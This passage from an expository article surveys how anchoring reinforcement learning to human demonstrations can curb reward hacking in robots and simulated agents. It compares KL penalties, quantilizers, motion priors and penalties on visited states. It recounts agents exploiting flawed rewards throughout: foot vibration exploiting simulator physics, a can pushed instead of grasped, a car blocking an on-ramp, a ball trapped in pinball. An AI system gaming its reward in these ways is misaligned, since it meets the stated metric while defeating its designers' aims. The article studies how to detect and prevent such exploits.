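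Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest having people drive alongside the agents in virtual reality. They also suggest pairing agents from separate training runs, which requires no human drivers. The same kind of comparison revealed DORA's private conventions in Diplomacy.

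## Robots: improving on demonstrations without unwanted shortcuts

Driving researchers can record hours of traffic, but a robot demonstration usually requires a person to guide the robot through the task, so a team may have only ten demonstrations. The reward is also often sparse, because it is easier to check whether a robot has finished than to score each movement. Zhao and colleagues gave their robot arms a reward of 10 for completing a task and subtracted 0.05 for each step that didn't complete it. Such a reward doesn't specify how the robot should move, so in simulation the robot can exploit errors in the simulated physics. On real hardware, an unnatural motion can break parts, as when the soccer robots' powerful kicks broke gears in their knees.

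### A style reward from 4.5 seconds of motion

In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot with a reward only for matching a commanded speed and turning rate. The robot learned to move at the right speed by vibrating its feet violently against the ground, but only by exploiting the simulator's inaccurate physics.

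Designers usually prevent this by adding penalties to the reward by hand. For comparison, the team used one such reward from earlier work, which has 13 extra terms, each with a weight that someone has to choose. Most of the terms penalize things like high torque, abrupt changes of action, collisions and hard footfalls.

Adversarial motion priors, a method from computer animation, replace these terms with a comparison to recorded movement. Animators have used it to make characters move like people. Escontrela and colleagues used 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd that was pacing, trotting, cantering and turning, and converted its poses to fit the robot's body. Training then repeats four steps:

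1. The robot moves, which produces pairs of successive states (s, s′), such as its joint angles before and after a step of the simulation.
2. A second network, the discriminator, learns to output +1 for pairs from the dog and −1 for pairs from the robot.
3. Each of the robot's pairs earns a style reward of max(0, 1 − ¼(D − 1)²), where D is the discriminator's output.
4. The robot learns by PPO from a total reward of 0.65 times the style reward plus 0.35 times the task reward.

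It is possible to work out what the style reward measures. Let d be how common a movement is in the recordings and p how common it is in the robot's own motion. Ignoring a term that stabilizes training, the best discriminator outputs (d − p)/(d + p), and the style reward becomes

1 − ( p/(p + d) )².

The reward is 0.75 for a movement that is equally common in the dog's motion and the robot's, 0.19 for one that is nine times as common in the robot's, and zero for one that the dog never makes.

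A KL penalty toward a cloned policy requires the demonstrator's actions in terms of the robot's own controls, which a dog can't provide. The discriminator compares only movements, so motion capture is enough.

The discriminator also has better information than a frozen clone about positions missing from the demonstrations, because it keeps training on the robot's latest motion. If the robot starts vibrating its feet, the discriminator trains on that motion and learns to score it low.

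Because the discriminator keeps changing, the style reward can also preserve variety, which a fixed reward for likely actions does not. If half the recording is pacing but the robot paces all the time, pacing is twice as common in the robot's motion as in the dog's, and the style reward for pacing falls from 0.75 to 0.56. But the style reward is weaker than reverse KL against an exploit with a very high task reward. Reverse KL can grow without limit, whereas the robot can lose at most 0.65 per step here, however strangely it moves. The method worked partly because the task reward per step also has a maximum.

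### Did it replace the hand-built penalties?

The table compares the three rewards in simulation. Cost of transport is the power the motors use divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed, so lower values mean more efficient walking.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | Speed, no style reward | Speed, hand-built terms | Speed, dog motion | Cost, no style reward | Cost, hand-built terms | Cost, dog motion |
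|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 14.03 | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 8.00 | 1.37 | 0.93 |
| 1.2 | 1.22 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 6.05 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| 1.6 | 1.61 | 1.67 | 1.52 | 5.18 | 1.41 | 1.12 |

The style reward replaced the 13 hand-built terms and lowered the cost of transport by 21–32%. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the robot picked up some of the efficiency that dogs evolved. It was slightly less accurate, walking 4–10% slower than commanded, while the robot trained with the hand-built terms walked 3–10% too fast.

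The robot without a style reward kept its average speed within 0.02 meters per second of the command, closer than the dog-style robot at every speed, but its cost of transport was 5 to 13 times as high. So removing the anchor raised the stated reward, at least judging by average speed, while giving a result further from what the designer wanted. This suggests that the anchor worked by suppressing unwanted shortcuts rather than by preserving earlier skills, since the robots had none to forget.

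The evidence from real hardware is less complete. The team ran the dog-style policy on an A1, a small four-legged robot. The robot followed a route with sharp turns and switched from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 meters per second. The paper describes these runs but doesn't report the number of falls or damaged parts. The team judged the unstyled policy too violent to try on the real robot. During training, they also varied friction, weight and motor strength and pushed the simulated robot at random, which should help a policy work outside the simulator. We therefore can't tell how much of the successful transfer came from the style reward.

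### Fine-tuning without a KL penalty

Vision-language-action models, which control robots from images and instructions, start with a kind of anchor because they first learn from demonstrations. They then need a way to stay near those demonstrations during reinforcement learning. A KL penalty is hard to apply to many of these models because they generate actions by gradually refining random noise, which doesn't readily give the probability of an action.

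But some teams leave out the penalty even when the probabilities are available. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model that picks its actions from a fixed list of 256 tokens, so a KL penalty would have been simple to compute. They removed it because training without a reference policy is faster and needs less memory, and because the penalty might have kept the robot from discovering new behavior.

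The method is a variant of GRPO. The model attempts the same simulated scene eight times and receives a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58, and training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. The program discards groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail, because their rewards don't distinguish one attempt from another.

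Li and colleagues also made two changes to encourage exploration. First, they sampled actions at a higher temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities. At their setting of 1.6, an action with a 1% probability and a single alternative at 99% comes up about 5% of the time. Second, they relaxed GRPO's limit on how much one round of training can raise an action's probability, from roughly 20% to 28%. The limit doesn't hold the model to its demonstrations, because at 28% per round an action's probability could rise from 1% to more than 50% in 16 rounds, and the team's training curves run to 300 steps.

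The table shows the cloned model's success rates before and after reinforcement learning. LIBERO and RoboTwin are simulated benchmarks, and RoboTwin's tasks use two arms.

| Test | Clone | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 50 demonstrations per task | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| LIBERO, one demonstration per task | 48.9% | 96.9% |
| RoboTwin 1.0 | 39.8% | 70.4% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 38.3% | 68.8% |
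| Real robot arms, four tasks | 17.5% | 38.5% |

The real arms ran policies trained only in simulation, for 50 trials per task. Most of the improvement came from stacking bowls, where the success rate rose from 38% to 70%, and ringing a bell, where it rose from 30% to 60%.

Training without the penalty didn't cause obvious forgetting. In a separate test, the team trained models on nine tasks and tracked their success on a tenth. Further cloning usually lowered success on the tenth task, often to zero, while reinforcement learning raised it. This agrees with the evidence from language models that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

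Reinforcement learning still needed demonstrations to start from. On five RoboTwin 2.0 tasks, a model with no demonstrations of the tasks never succeeded, so it had no rewards to learn from and its success rate stayed at 0% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 7.3% to 25.4% with 100 demonstrations per task, and from 28.2% to 50.4% with 1,000.

Li and colleagues tested their exploration changes separately, and each added 10 to 15 percentage points on LIBERO's long tasks. They don't report a run with the KL penalty restored, so their results show that a model can improve without the penalty, but not that the penalty would have made it do worse. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also omits the penalty, since its PPO loss has no term for a reference policy. Other teams return to supervised learning between rounds of reinforcement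 learning. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two such methods, ConRFT and iRe-VLA. According to Zhao and colleagues, iRe-VLA trains only a small part of the network during its reinforcement rounds, then trains more of the network on the successful runs.

### When a push replaces a grasp

In one RoboTwin 2.0 task, a robot has to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasps the can, carries it over and puts it down. After reinforcement learning, it pushed the can into place instead. It also switched to pushing in a task that required placing one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this behavior "pushcut", short for "push-driven shortcut", and present it as a more efficient solution that the model discovered by itself.

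A push could replace a grasp because both earn a reward of 1 if the can ends up in the right place, so training favors whichever succeeds more often. A push involves fewer steps that can go wrong than a grasp, which can slip. Success on the can task rose from 28.1% to 61.2%, although the paper doesn't report how much of the increase came from pushing.

A KL penalty could easily have prevented the change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a push succeeds 60% of the time and a grasp 30%, and that the reference policy pushes once in 10,000 attempts. If we treat the choice between them as a single decision, the robot would push and grasp equally often at λ = 0.3/ln 10,000, or about 0.033. At λ = 0.05, it would push only about 4% of the time. The penalty would have the same effect on an equally rare action that merely fooled the success check, so the designer has to consider the purpose of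 the task to tell an improvement from a shortcut.

If the aim is to have a sealed can beside the pot, pushing it there is a legitimate improvement. It becomes an exploit if the can is open and full, if the push would knock over something in its path, or if the robot was supposed to learn to grasp. It is also an exploit if the can slides easily only because the simulated friction is too low.

A designer could separate these cases by putting an obstacle between the can and the pot, or by moving the target onto a shelf, to see whether the robot goes back to grasping or has lost that skill and keeps pushing. Trials on a real table would test whether the push depends on the simulator's friction. Li and colleagues' real-robot tests included neither of the tasks in which they saw pushing, so it is unclear whether the push works outside the simulator.

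### Steering a frozen policy

A more restrictive approach leaves the clone unchanged and uses reinforcement learning to train a small second policy that chooses the clone's input noise. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) does this with diffusion policies, a common type of clone that turns random noise into robot actions. The second policy's action is the noise it chooses, and the clone is part of its environment.

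Different noise often leads to nearly the same action, especially when demonstrators always did much the same thing. The team used this to save practice time. One network learns the value of actions from the robot's experience. A second network learns the value of noise from the first network's estimates for the actions the clone produces from that noise. The second network can then estimate the value of noise that the robot has never tried. On one simulated task, this halved the number of attempts the robot needed.

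Noise steering also worked on real robot arms. A clone trained on ten demonstrations put a cube into a bowl in 2 of 10 trials. After about 40 practice episodes with noise steering, it succeeded in 9 of 10. RLPD, a standard method that learns from both the demonstrations and new practice, never succeeded within the same amount of practice, even when a person stepped in to correct it.

The team also steered π0, a general-purpose robot model with 3.3 billion parameters. After 80 episodes, it turned on a toaster in 18 of 20 trials, up from 5 of 20. It put a spoon on a plate in 19 of 20 trials, up from 15 of 20, but that difference could be due to chance.

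Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that the robot needs no penalty to stay within the range of demonstrated behavior, because the clone produces every action. This should prevent most unexpected behavior. If every demonstrator grasped the can, the frozen clone probably can't push it, whatever noise it receives. But the robot also can't find improvements outside that range. The clone need not be good at the task, but it must show some ability, or there is nothing to steer toward. In a simulated test, clones of inexperienced operators performed worse at first but soon caught up with clones of skilled ones. The robot can still learn to repeat rare mistakes, because the objective doesn't penalize unusual noise.

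### Adding a correction

Another approach leaves the clone fixed and adds a learned correction to its actions. Wagenmaker and colleagues compared their noise steering method with RESIP, which takes this approach, on two simulated tasks. On a pick-and-place task, π0 succeeded about 20% of the time. Noise steering raised that to nearly 100%, while RESIP didn't improve it significantly.

The researchers believe that steering makes better use of what π0 has already learned. π0 may also have failed too often for a small correction to help. Because it outputs 50 future actions at once, each with 32 numbers, the correction has to adjust 1,600 numbers. Two tasks are too few to dismiss corrections in general.

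### Labeling actions as good or bad

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, keeps its robots near recorded behavior by labeling the recorded actions and training on them. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) first train a value network to predict how many steps remain until the robot succeeds. They use this network to estimate each recorded action's advantage and attach the text "Advantage: positive" if it exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" if it doesn't. The robot's model then learns by ordinary supervised learning to predict all the actions, good and bad, given their labels. When the robot is operating, the team always gives the model the positive label.

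Bayes' rule shows what this does. Write τ(a) for the probability of an action in the recorded data and q for the share of actions in a situation that carry the positive label. A model that fits the data perfectly then gives each positively labeled action a probability of

τ(a)/q,

and every other action a probability of zero. This is a quantilizer, except that the designer sets a threshold for the advantage and the fraction q follows from it. If 30% of actions count as good, the cap is 3.3 times an action's probability in the data.

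The limit is looser in practice than this suggests. Where almost every recorded action was bad, q is small, so the multiplier is large. The team also adds the robot's own attempts to the data after each round. The reference policy then reflects a mixture of people and earlier versions of the robot, and two rounds at q = 0.3 could multiply an action's probability by up to 11. Amin and colleagues keep the demonstrations in the data and restart from the original pretrained model each round, which they found useful for avoiding drift.

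People also intervene in some attempts, and the team labels all their corrections as good. This assumes that operators always correct the robot well, which is doubtful given the clumsy interventions in Zhao and colleagues' work.

The method made the robots faster as well as more reliable. The reward subtracts 1 for every step until success, so finishing sooner earns a higher total reward. Compared with a model fine-tuned on demonstrations, the final robots completed more than twice as many tasks per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and they failed about half as often. The comparison model was pretrained with advantage labels, so it was not trained by cloning alone. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The robots already folded T-shirts and shorts successfully nearly every time, but two rounds of 300 attempts each still raised the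 number completed per hour by 50%.

Amin and colleagues also tried two alternatives on the same data. PPO was stable only with a very tight limit on each update and performed poorly. Advantage-weighted regression, which clones good actions more strongly than bad ones, succeeded reasonably often, but the robots were slower.

One experiment targeted a specific fault in the demonstration-trained model, which often folded a T-shirt incorrectly, for example with the collar facing down, when it started from a particular position. The team counted only folds with the collar centered and facing up as successes and ran two rounds of 600 attempts. The robot then succeeded 97% of the time, without new demonstrations or interventions. The more precise reward removed a fault in the cloned behavior that a stronger anchor would have tended to preserve.

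### How often unwanted behavior gets measured

Two of these four main robot studies measured an unwanted behavior separately from task success, and each measured only one. Escontrela and colleagues used energy as a measure of violent motion, and Amin and colleagues tested the badly folded shirt. Li and colleagues describe pushing and show pictures of it but don't count how often it happens. Wagenmaker and colleagues' main results are success rates and rewards.

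Amin and colleagues' success rates include some of this information. People judged each attempt on several aspects of quality, and spilling the coffee counted as a failure. But the paper combines those judgments into a single label. In box assembly, most of the remaining failures happened because the robot ran out of time. The paper doesn't break down failures on the other tasks this way.

In simulation, a success rate also includes any exploit that passes the automatic check. The 61.2% for the can task includes any push that left the can in the right place. Someone would have to watch the recorded attempts to find out how many there were and whether any would have spilled the can.

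## Testing whether the anchor stopped exploits, and what it cost

An anchored agent can behave better than an unanchored one for reasons other than the anchor suppressing an exploit. It may have kept a useful skill, started from a better policy, or optimized the flawed reward less thoroughly. The AlphaStar team credited human data with keeping its agent from exploiting superhuman control, but reported no comparison that could rule out other causes.

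### Designing the comparison

Much of the evidence on specification gaming is observational, according to *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), because researchers notice exploits only after training. A researcher who picks the exploit from the unanchored agent's recordings will probably find less of it in any other agent, even one that exploits something else. It is better to name the exploit before training and write a program that counts it.

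The researcher also needs a measure of the true aim that is not used in training. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) provides one in each of its small test worlds, as a performance function hidden from the agent. With a physical robot, people could score recorded runs instead. If the researcher uses this score to choose λ, the final comparison needs fresh runs, because the chosen λ may have scored well partly by luck.

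The anchored agent then needs four comparisons.

| Compare it with | Question answered |
|---|---|
| The reference policy | Did reinforcement learning improve on imitation? |
| An unanchored agent trained without human data | Does the exploit appear when nothing discourages it? |
| An agent that starts as the clone but has no penalty | Was a human starting point enough? |
| An unanchored agent stopped early, at the anchored agent's training reward | Was less optimization enough? |

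The last comparison matters because any effective penalty lowers the training reward an agent reaches. An agent that has optimized a flawed reward less will often exploit it less, even if it has learned nothing from human demonstrations. To run this comparison, the researcher saves copies of the unanchored agent throughout training and picks the one whose training reward matches the anchored agent's.

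### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Agent | Training reward | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50 | 50 |
| Unanchored | 100 | 40 |
| Anchored | 80 | 70 |
| Unanchored, stopped early | 80 | 68 |

In the first three rows, training lowers the true score by 10 points without the anchor and raises it by 20 with the anchor. The agent stopped early scores 68 without a penalty, so 28 of the 30 points between the anchored and unanchored agents come from optimizing less. The human data can account for only the other 2.

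Those 2 points could also be due to chance. If the true score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3, the researcher would need about 18 runs of each agent for a 2-point difference to equal two standard errors. If the early-stopped agent had scored 45, the human data would account for 25 of the 30 points, and a few runs would be enough to show it.

The conclusion also depends on how the stopped agent began. If it began as a clone, its behavior may still be close to human when training stops, so its score of 68 would partly reflect the human data. The comparison would then show only that the penalty adds little to an agent that starts as a clone. Measuring the effect of the human data requires an agent trained from scratch.

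An anchor could still be more convenient than early stopping, because the anchored agent may stay at a reward of 80 however long it trains, while the unanchored agent learns a good policy and then a bad one as training continues. But the designer has to choose λ, which can be as hard as choosing when to stop.

### Carey's altered games

Carey's quantilizer experiments come close to this design because he altered the rewards himself. In Mountain Car, the goal is to drive a car to a finish line on the right as quickly as possible, but Carey rewarded the agent at each step for how far right it was. The agent stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing. In Hopper, the goal is to make a simulated robot hop forward without falling, but Carey rewarded the agent for the robot's average forward lean at the ankle, so it leaned forward and fell over.

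In Video Pinball, the training reward was the game score. The true score was the game score minus a penalty for the time the ball spent trapped between two bumpers, where an agent can keep it bouncing indefinitely by nudging the table. This exploit was identified before the test, and a hard-coded detector measured how long the ball was trapped.

The Hopper reward was reasonable for human play because leaning forward correlated with better hopping in the 3,835 human demonstrations. The correlation stopped holding only when an agent maximized lean itself.

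Quantilization beat reinforcement learning, which exploited the flawed reward in every game, but it clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper. Carey writes more broadly in his abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines. In Mountain Car, selecting demonstrations by the flawed reward may have favored players who lingered on the right-hand hill, since each extra step there earned more reward.

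Carey's experiment is good evidence that human data can prevent known exploits, but it doesn't test a KL penalty. His quantilizers used no reinforcement learning and cloned only the highest-ranked episodes. He also didn't test agents that started as clones or stopped training early.

### Penalties on visited states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested such penalties directly. In their traffic simulation, a few automated cars share a highway and its on-ramp with simulated human drivers. The true aim is a short average commute, but the training reward is average speed. An agent trained on this reward alone stops its car on the ramp. The cars behind it wait indefinitely, while the highway traffic moves freely and raises the average speed.

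The tests used three other simulators with known flaws. In one, an agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, with a reward that emphasizes the cost of treatment over the patient's health. In another, an agent sets lockdown rules in a pandemic, with a reward that omits their political downsides. The resulting policy keeps strict lockdowns even when infection rates are low, according to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which reuses these environments. In the third, a small gridworld, a robot earns reward for watering tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered.

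Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on actions, the usual kind, with penalties on visited states. A penalty on actions compares what the agent and the reference policy would do in the same situation. A penalty on visited states compares how often they get into each situation. Write μ_π for the share of time that the agent spends in a situation taking a certain action (with later steps discounted), and μ_τ for the reference policy's share. The team measured the difference with KL divergence and with the chi-squared divergence,

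χ² = average of ( μ_π/μ_τ − 1 ),

where the average is over the agent's own visits. If an agent is in a situation 1,000 times as often as the reference policy, each visit contributes 6.9 to the KL average and 999 to the χ² average. χ² is therefore much harsher on situations that the reference policy seldom reaches.

The team couldn't calculate these shares directly in a large simulator, so it trained a discriminator, similar to the one used for the robot trained on dog motion, to distinguish the agent's visits from the reference policy's. It used the discriminator's output to estimate the ratio μ_π/μ_τ, then reduced the agent's reward in proportion to that estimate for χ², or to its logarithm for KL.

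The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best strength found for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Agent | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 | 6.33 |
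| KL on visited states and actions | −1.25 | −48.9 | −11.73 | 6.86 |
| χ² on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 | 8.54 |

Except in the tomato world, the agents began as copies of the reference policy, but without a penalty, this good starting point wasn't enough to stop exploits. In traffic, the unpenalized agent's true reward ended up 25 times as negative as the reference policy's.

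A KL penalty on actions prevented this collapse everywhere, and in traffic it clearly improved on the reference policy. In the glucose simulator, none of the 14 penalty strengths tested beat the reference policy, but penalties on visited states reduced the patient's health risk by about a third.

The results are somewhat optimistic because the team used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength, which a designer with only the flawed reward couldn't do. In traffic, the KL penalty on actions worked best at a strength of 0.00025, but at 0.0001 the true reward was −45.72. A cautious designer might choose ten times the best strength, which gave −1.98 and kept only about a third of the best strength's improvement over the reference policy.

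Laidlaw and colleagues don't report comparing their agents with ones whose training was stopped early, so some of the anchor's benefit may come from optimizing less. Most of the reference policies also didn't come from people. The traffic policy imitated the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula, and the glucose policy imitated an automatic insulin controller. The pandemic policy was closer to human behavior because it imitated a mix of hand-written strategies and ones governments had used.

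### How small differences in actions add up

A policy can stay close to the reference in every action and still lead to a very different outcome. To save money, the glucose agent gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy would have. Each dose looked ordinary, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference policy's doses follow a bell curve and the agent's average dose is half a standard deviation lower. The KL divergence for one dose is only 0.125, about the same as for always taking an action that people take 88% of the time. After 100 doses, the patient has received 50 standard deviations less insulin than expected. Chance would typically change the reference policy's total by only about 10, so the agent's total is one that the reference policy would almost never produce. (Real patients clear insulin from the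 body, so a simple sum exaggerates the effect.)

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on actions can't rule this out in general. For a very broad class of such penalties, at any scale, there is a task where an agent improves the penalized objective while the true reward falls below the reference policy's. Their proof uses a policy that occasionally moves from a good state to a bad one and can't return. If the reference policy has a 1% chance of moving at each step and the agent has a 2% chance, the divergence in the good state is about 0.004 per step. Over 100 steps, the chance of ending in the bad state is 63% for the reference policy and 87% for the agent.

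For penalties on visited states, they prove a lower bound. Let r be the correlation between the training reward and the true reward across everything the reference policy does. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) · [ training improvement − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ],

where each improvement is relative to the reference policy and in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. With r = 0.8, a training improvement of 1 and χ² = 2, the true reward must rise by at least 0.19. If the agent strays further for the same training improvement, so that χ² = 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

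To use the bound, a designer has to estimate r, for example by having people score a sample of the reference policy's behavior. The bound also requires the agent to avoid situations that the reference policy never visits. It explains why the penalty can work, but training may not find a policy with a positive bound.

### Newer experiments

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, compared this method with a more pessimistic one in five environments. The pessimistic method maximizes the agent's score under the worst reward function that still has the assumed correlation with the training reward. Its objective is nearly the same as the earlier method's, but it scales the penalty differently and subtracts the square of the agent's average training reward from χ². They report that it had better worst-case results in every environment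 and more consistent results across a wide range of correlations. This supports applying the penalty to visited states, although it is stronger evidence about the best form of penalty than about whether human data are necessary.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a method that screens experiences with unexpected rewards instead of using a reference policy. When the agent has such an experience, the method briefly trains two copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without it. It scores both using the agent's current estimates of reward and long-run value, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. The method needs some initial data without exploits so that these estimates start out sound.

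On three simulated robot tasks with flawed rewards, they compared their method with an ordinary agent, an agent trained on the true reward and a policy frozen after its initial training. In one task, an arm could earn a spurious bonus of 50 by staying in a small region for 15 frames. In all three, the ordinary agents exploited the flaw and the frozen policy did much worse than the agent trained on the true reward. Their method did about as well as that agent, so preventing an exploit doesn't always require staying near a reference policy.

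### What a good result can hide

If the demonstrators already use an exploit, the reference policy will include it, and the penalty will help preserve it. A discussion of the LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* raises the extreme case in which every teacher exploits the metric as far as possible. The comparisons above would then correctly show that the anchored agent is no worse than its demonstrators, but this wouldn't help, because the demonstrators exploit the metric too. Running the exploit counter on the demonstrations before training would reveal the problem.

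An exploit can also consist of individually ordinary actions. Drivers often wait on a ramp for a gap in traffic, so a counter that checks single actions would miss the car that never merges. The researcher has to measure behavior over whole episodes, such as the longest wait on the ramp or the patient's glucose over a day.

The anchor may also suppress legitimate improvements, and a test that contains only an exploit can't detect this. In the red-light example, with the λ that held back the dodge, the policy took the legal side street only slightly more often than people did. If an improvement earns less than the exploit and is also further from human behavior, no λ will make the policy favor it over the exploit. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge a related limit: their bound can't guarantee an improvement that requires visiting a state the reference policy never visits.

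A fair test therefore includes a known improvement as well as a known exploit. Opryshko and colleagues tested both in a small world where the agent should push a box upward. In one version, a bonus of 5 rewards the agent for pushing the box down instead. In the other, the agent can collect the bonus and still push the box up, so a good safeguard should allow it. Their method blocked the exploit in the first version and accepted every experience in the second.

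Naming the exploit in advance creates a different problem, because a designer who can name an exploit can also penalize it directly. The agent in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* discovered two exploits, and adding a constraint against them removed both from its final policy. Laidlaw and colleagues object that such constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to designing constraints. An anchor is most useful against exploits that nobody has thought of. To test whether it stops them, a researcher can build two flaws into the reward, choose λ while looking at only one, and then count how often the agent exploits the other.

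### Stating the cost

The clearest measure of lost performance is the gap between the anchored agent and one trained on the true reward. In the worked example, the reference policy scored 50 and the anchored agent scored 70. If an agent trained on the true score reached 90, the anchored agent would have gained 20 of a possible 40 points, or half the possible improvement.

By this measure, the χ² penalty on visited states and actions achieved 84% of the possible improvement in traffic and 86% in the glucose simulator, but only 11% in the pandemic, where the best penalty of any kind reached 21%. The pandemic agent avoided a disastrous policy but gave up most of the available improvement. In the tomato world, the penalized agent outscored the one trained on the true reward, so the score from training on the true reward isn't always an upper limit.

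Researchers can train such an agent only when they have built the flaw themselves or can calculate the true aim. Otherwise, they can report slower completion and added errors. Cornelisse and colleagues' anchored driving agent took 68% longer per trip than the unanchored one. Much of that difference may come from the unanchored agent's unnatural acceleration, which a reward for reaching a goal encourages, as *SPACeR* also notes. The anchor has hurt performance only to the extent that its agent is slower than careful human drivers. That comparison should include only trips that all the agents and human drivers completed, since an agent that fails on the long trips would otherwise look fast.

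Each type of error should be reported separately, because a combined score can hide an increase in one type and a decrease in another. With 30 minutes of human data, anchoring barely changed the success rate of Cornelisse and colleagues' agent. But for every 10,000 trips, the anchored agent had about 140 fewer at-fault collisions and left the road about 80 more times. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious the errors are. A realism score is a poor measure of that, since it can reward an agent for reproducing errors in the recordings. Some of the 80 extra cases may also be false alarms, so someone would have to watch them to count the real mistakes.
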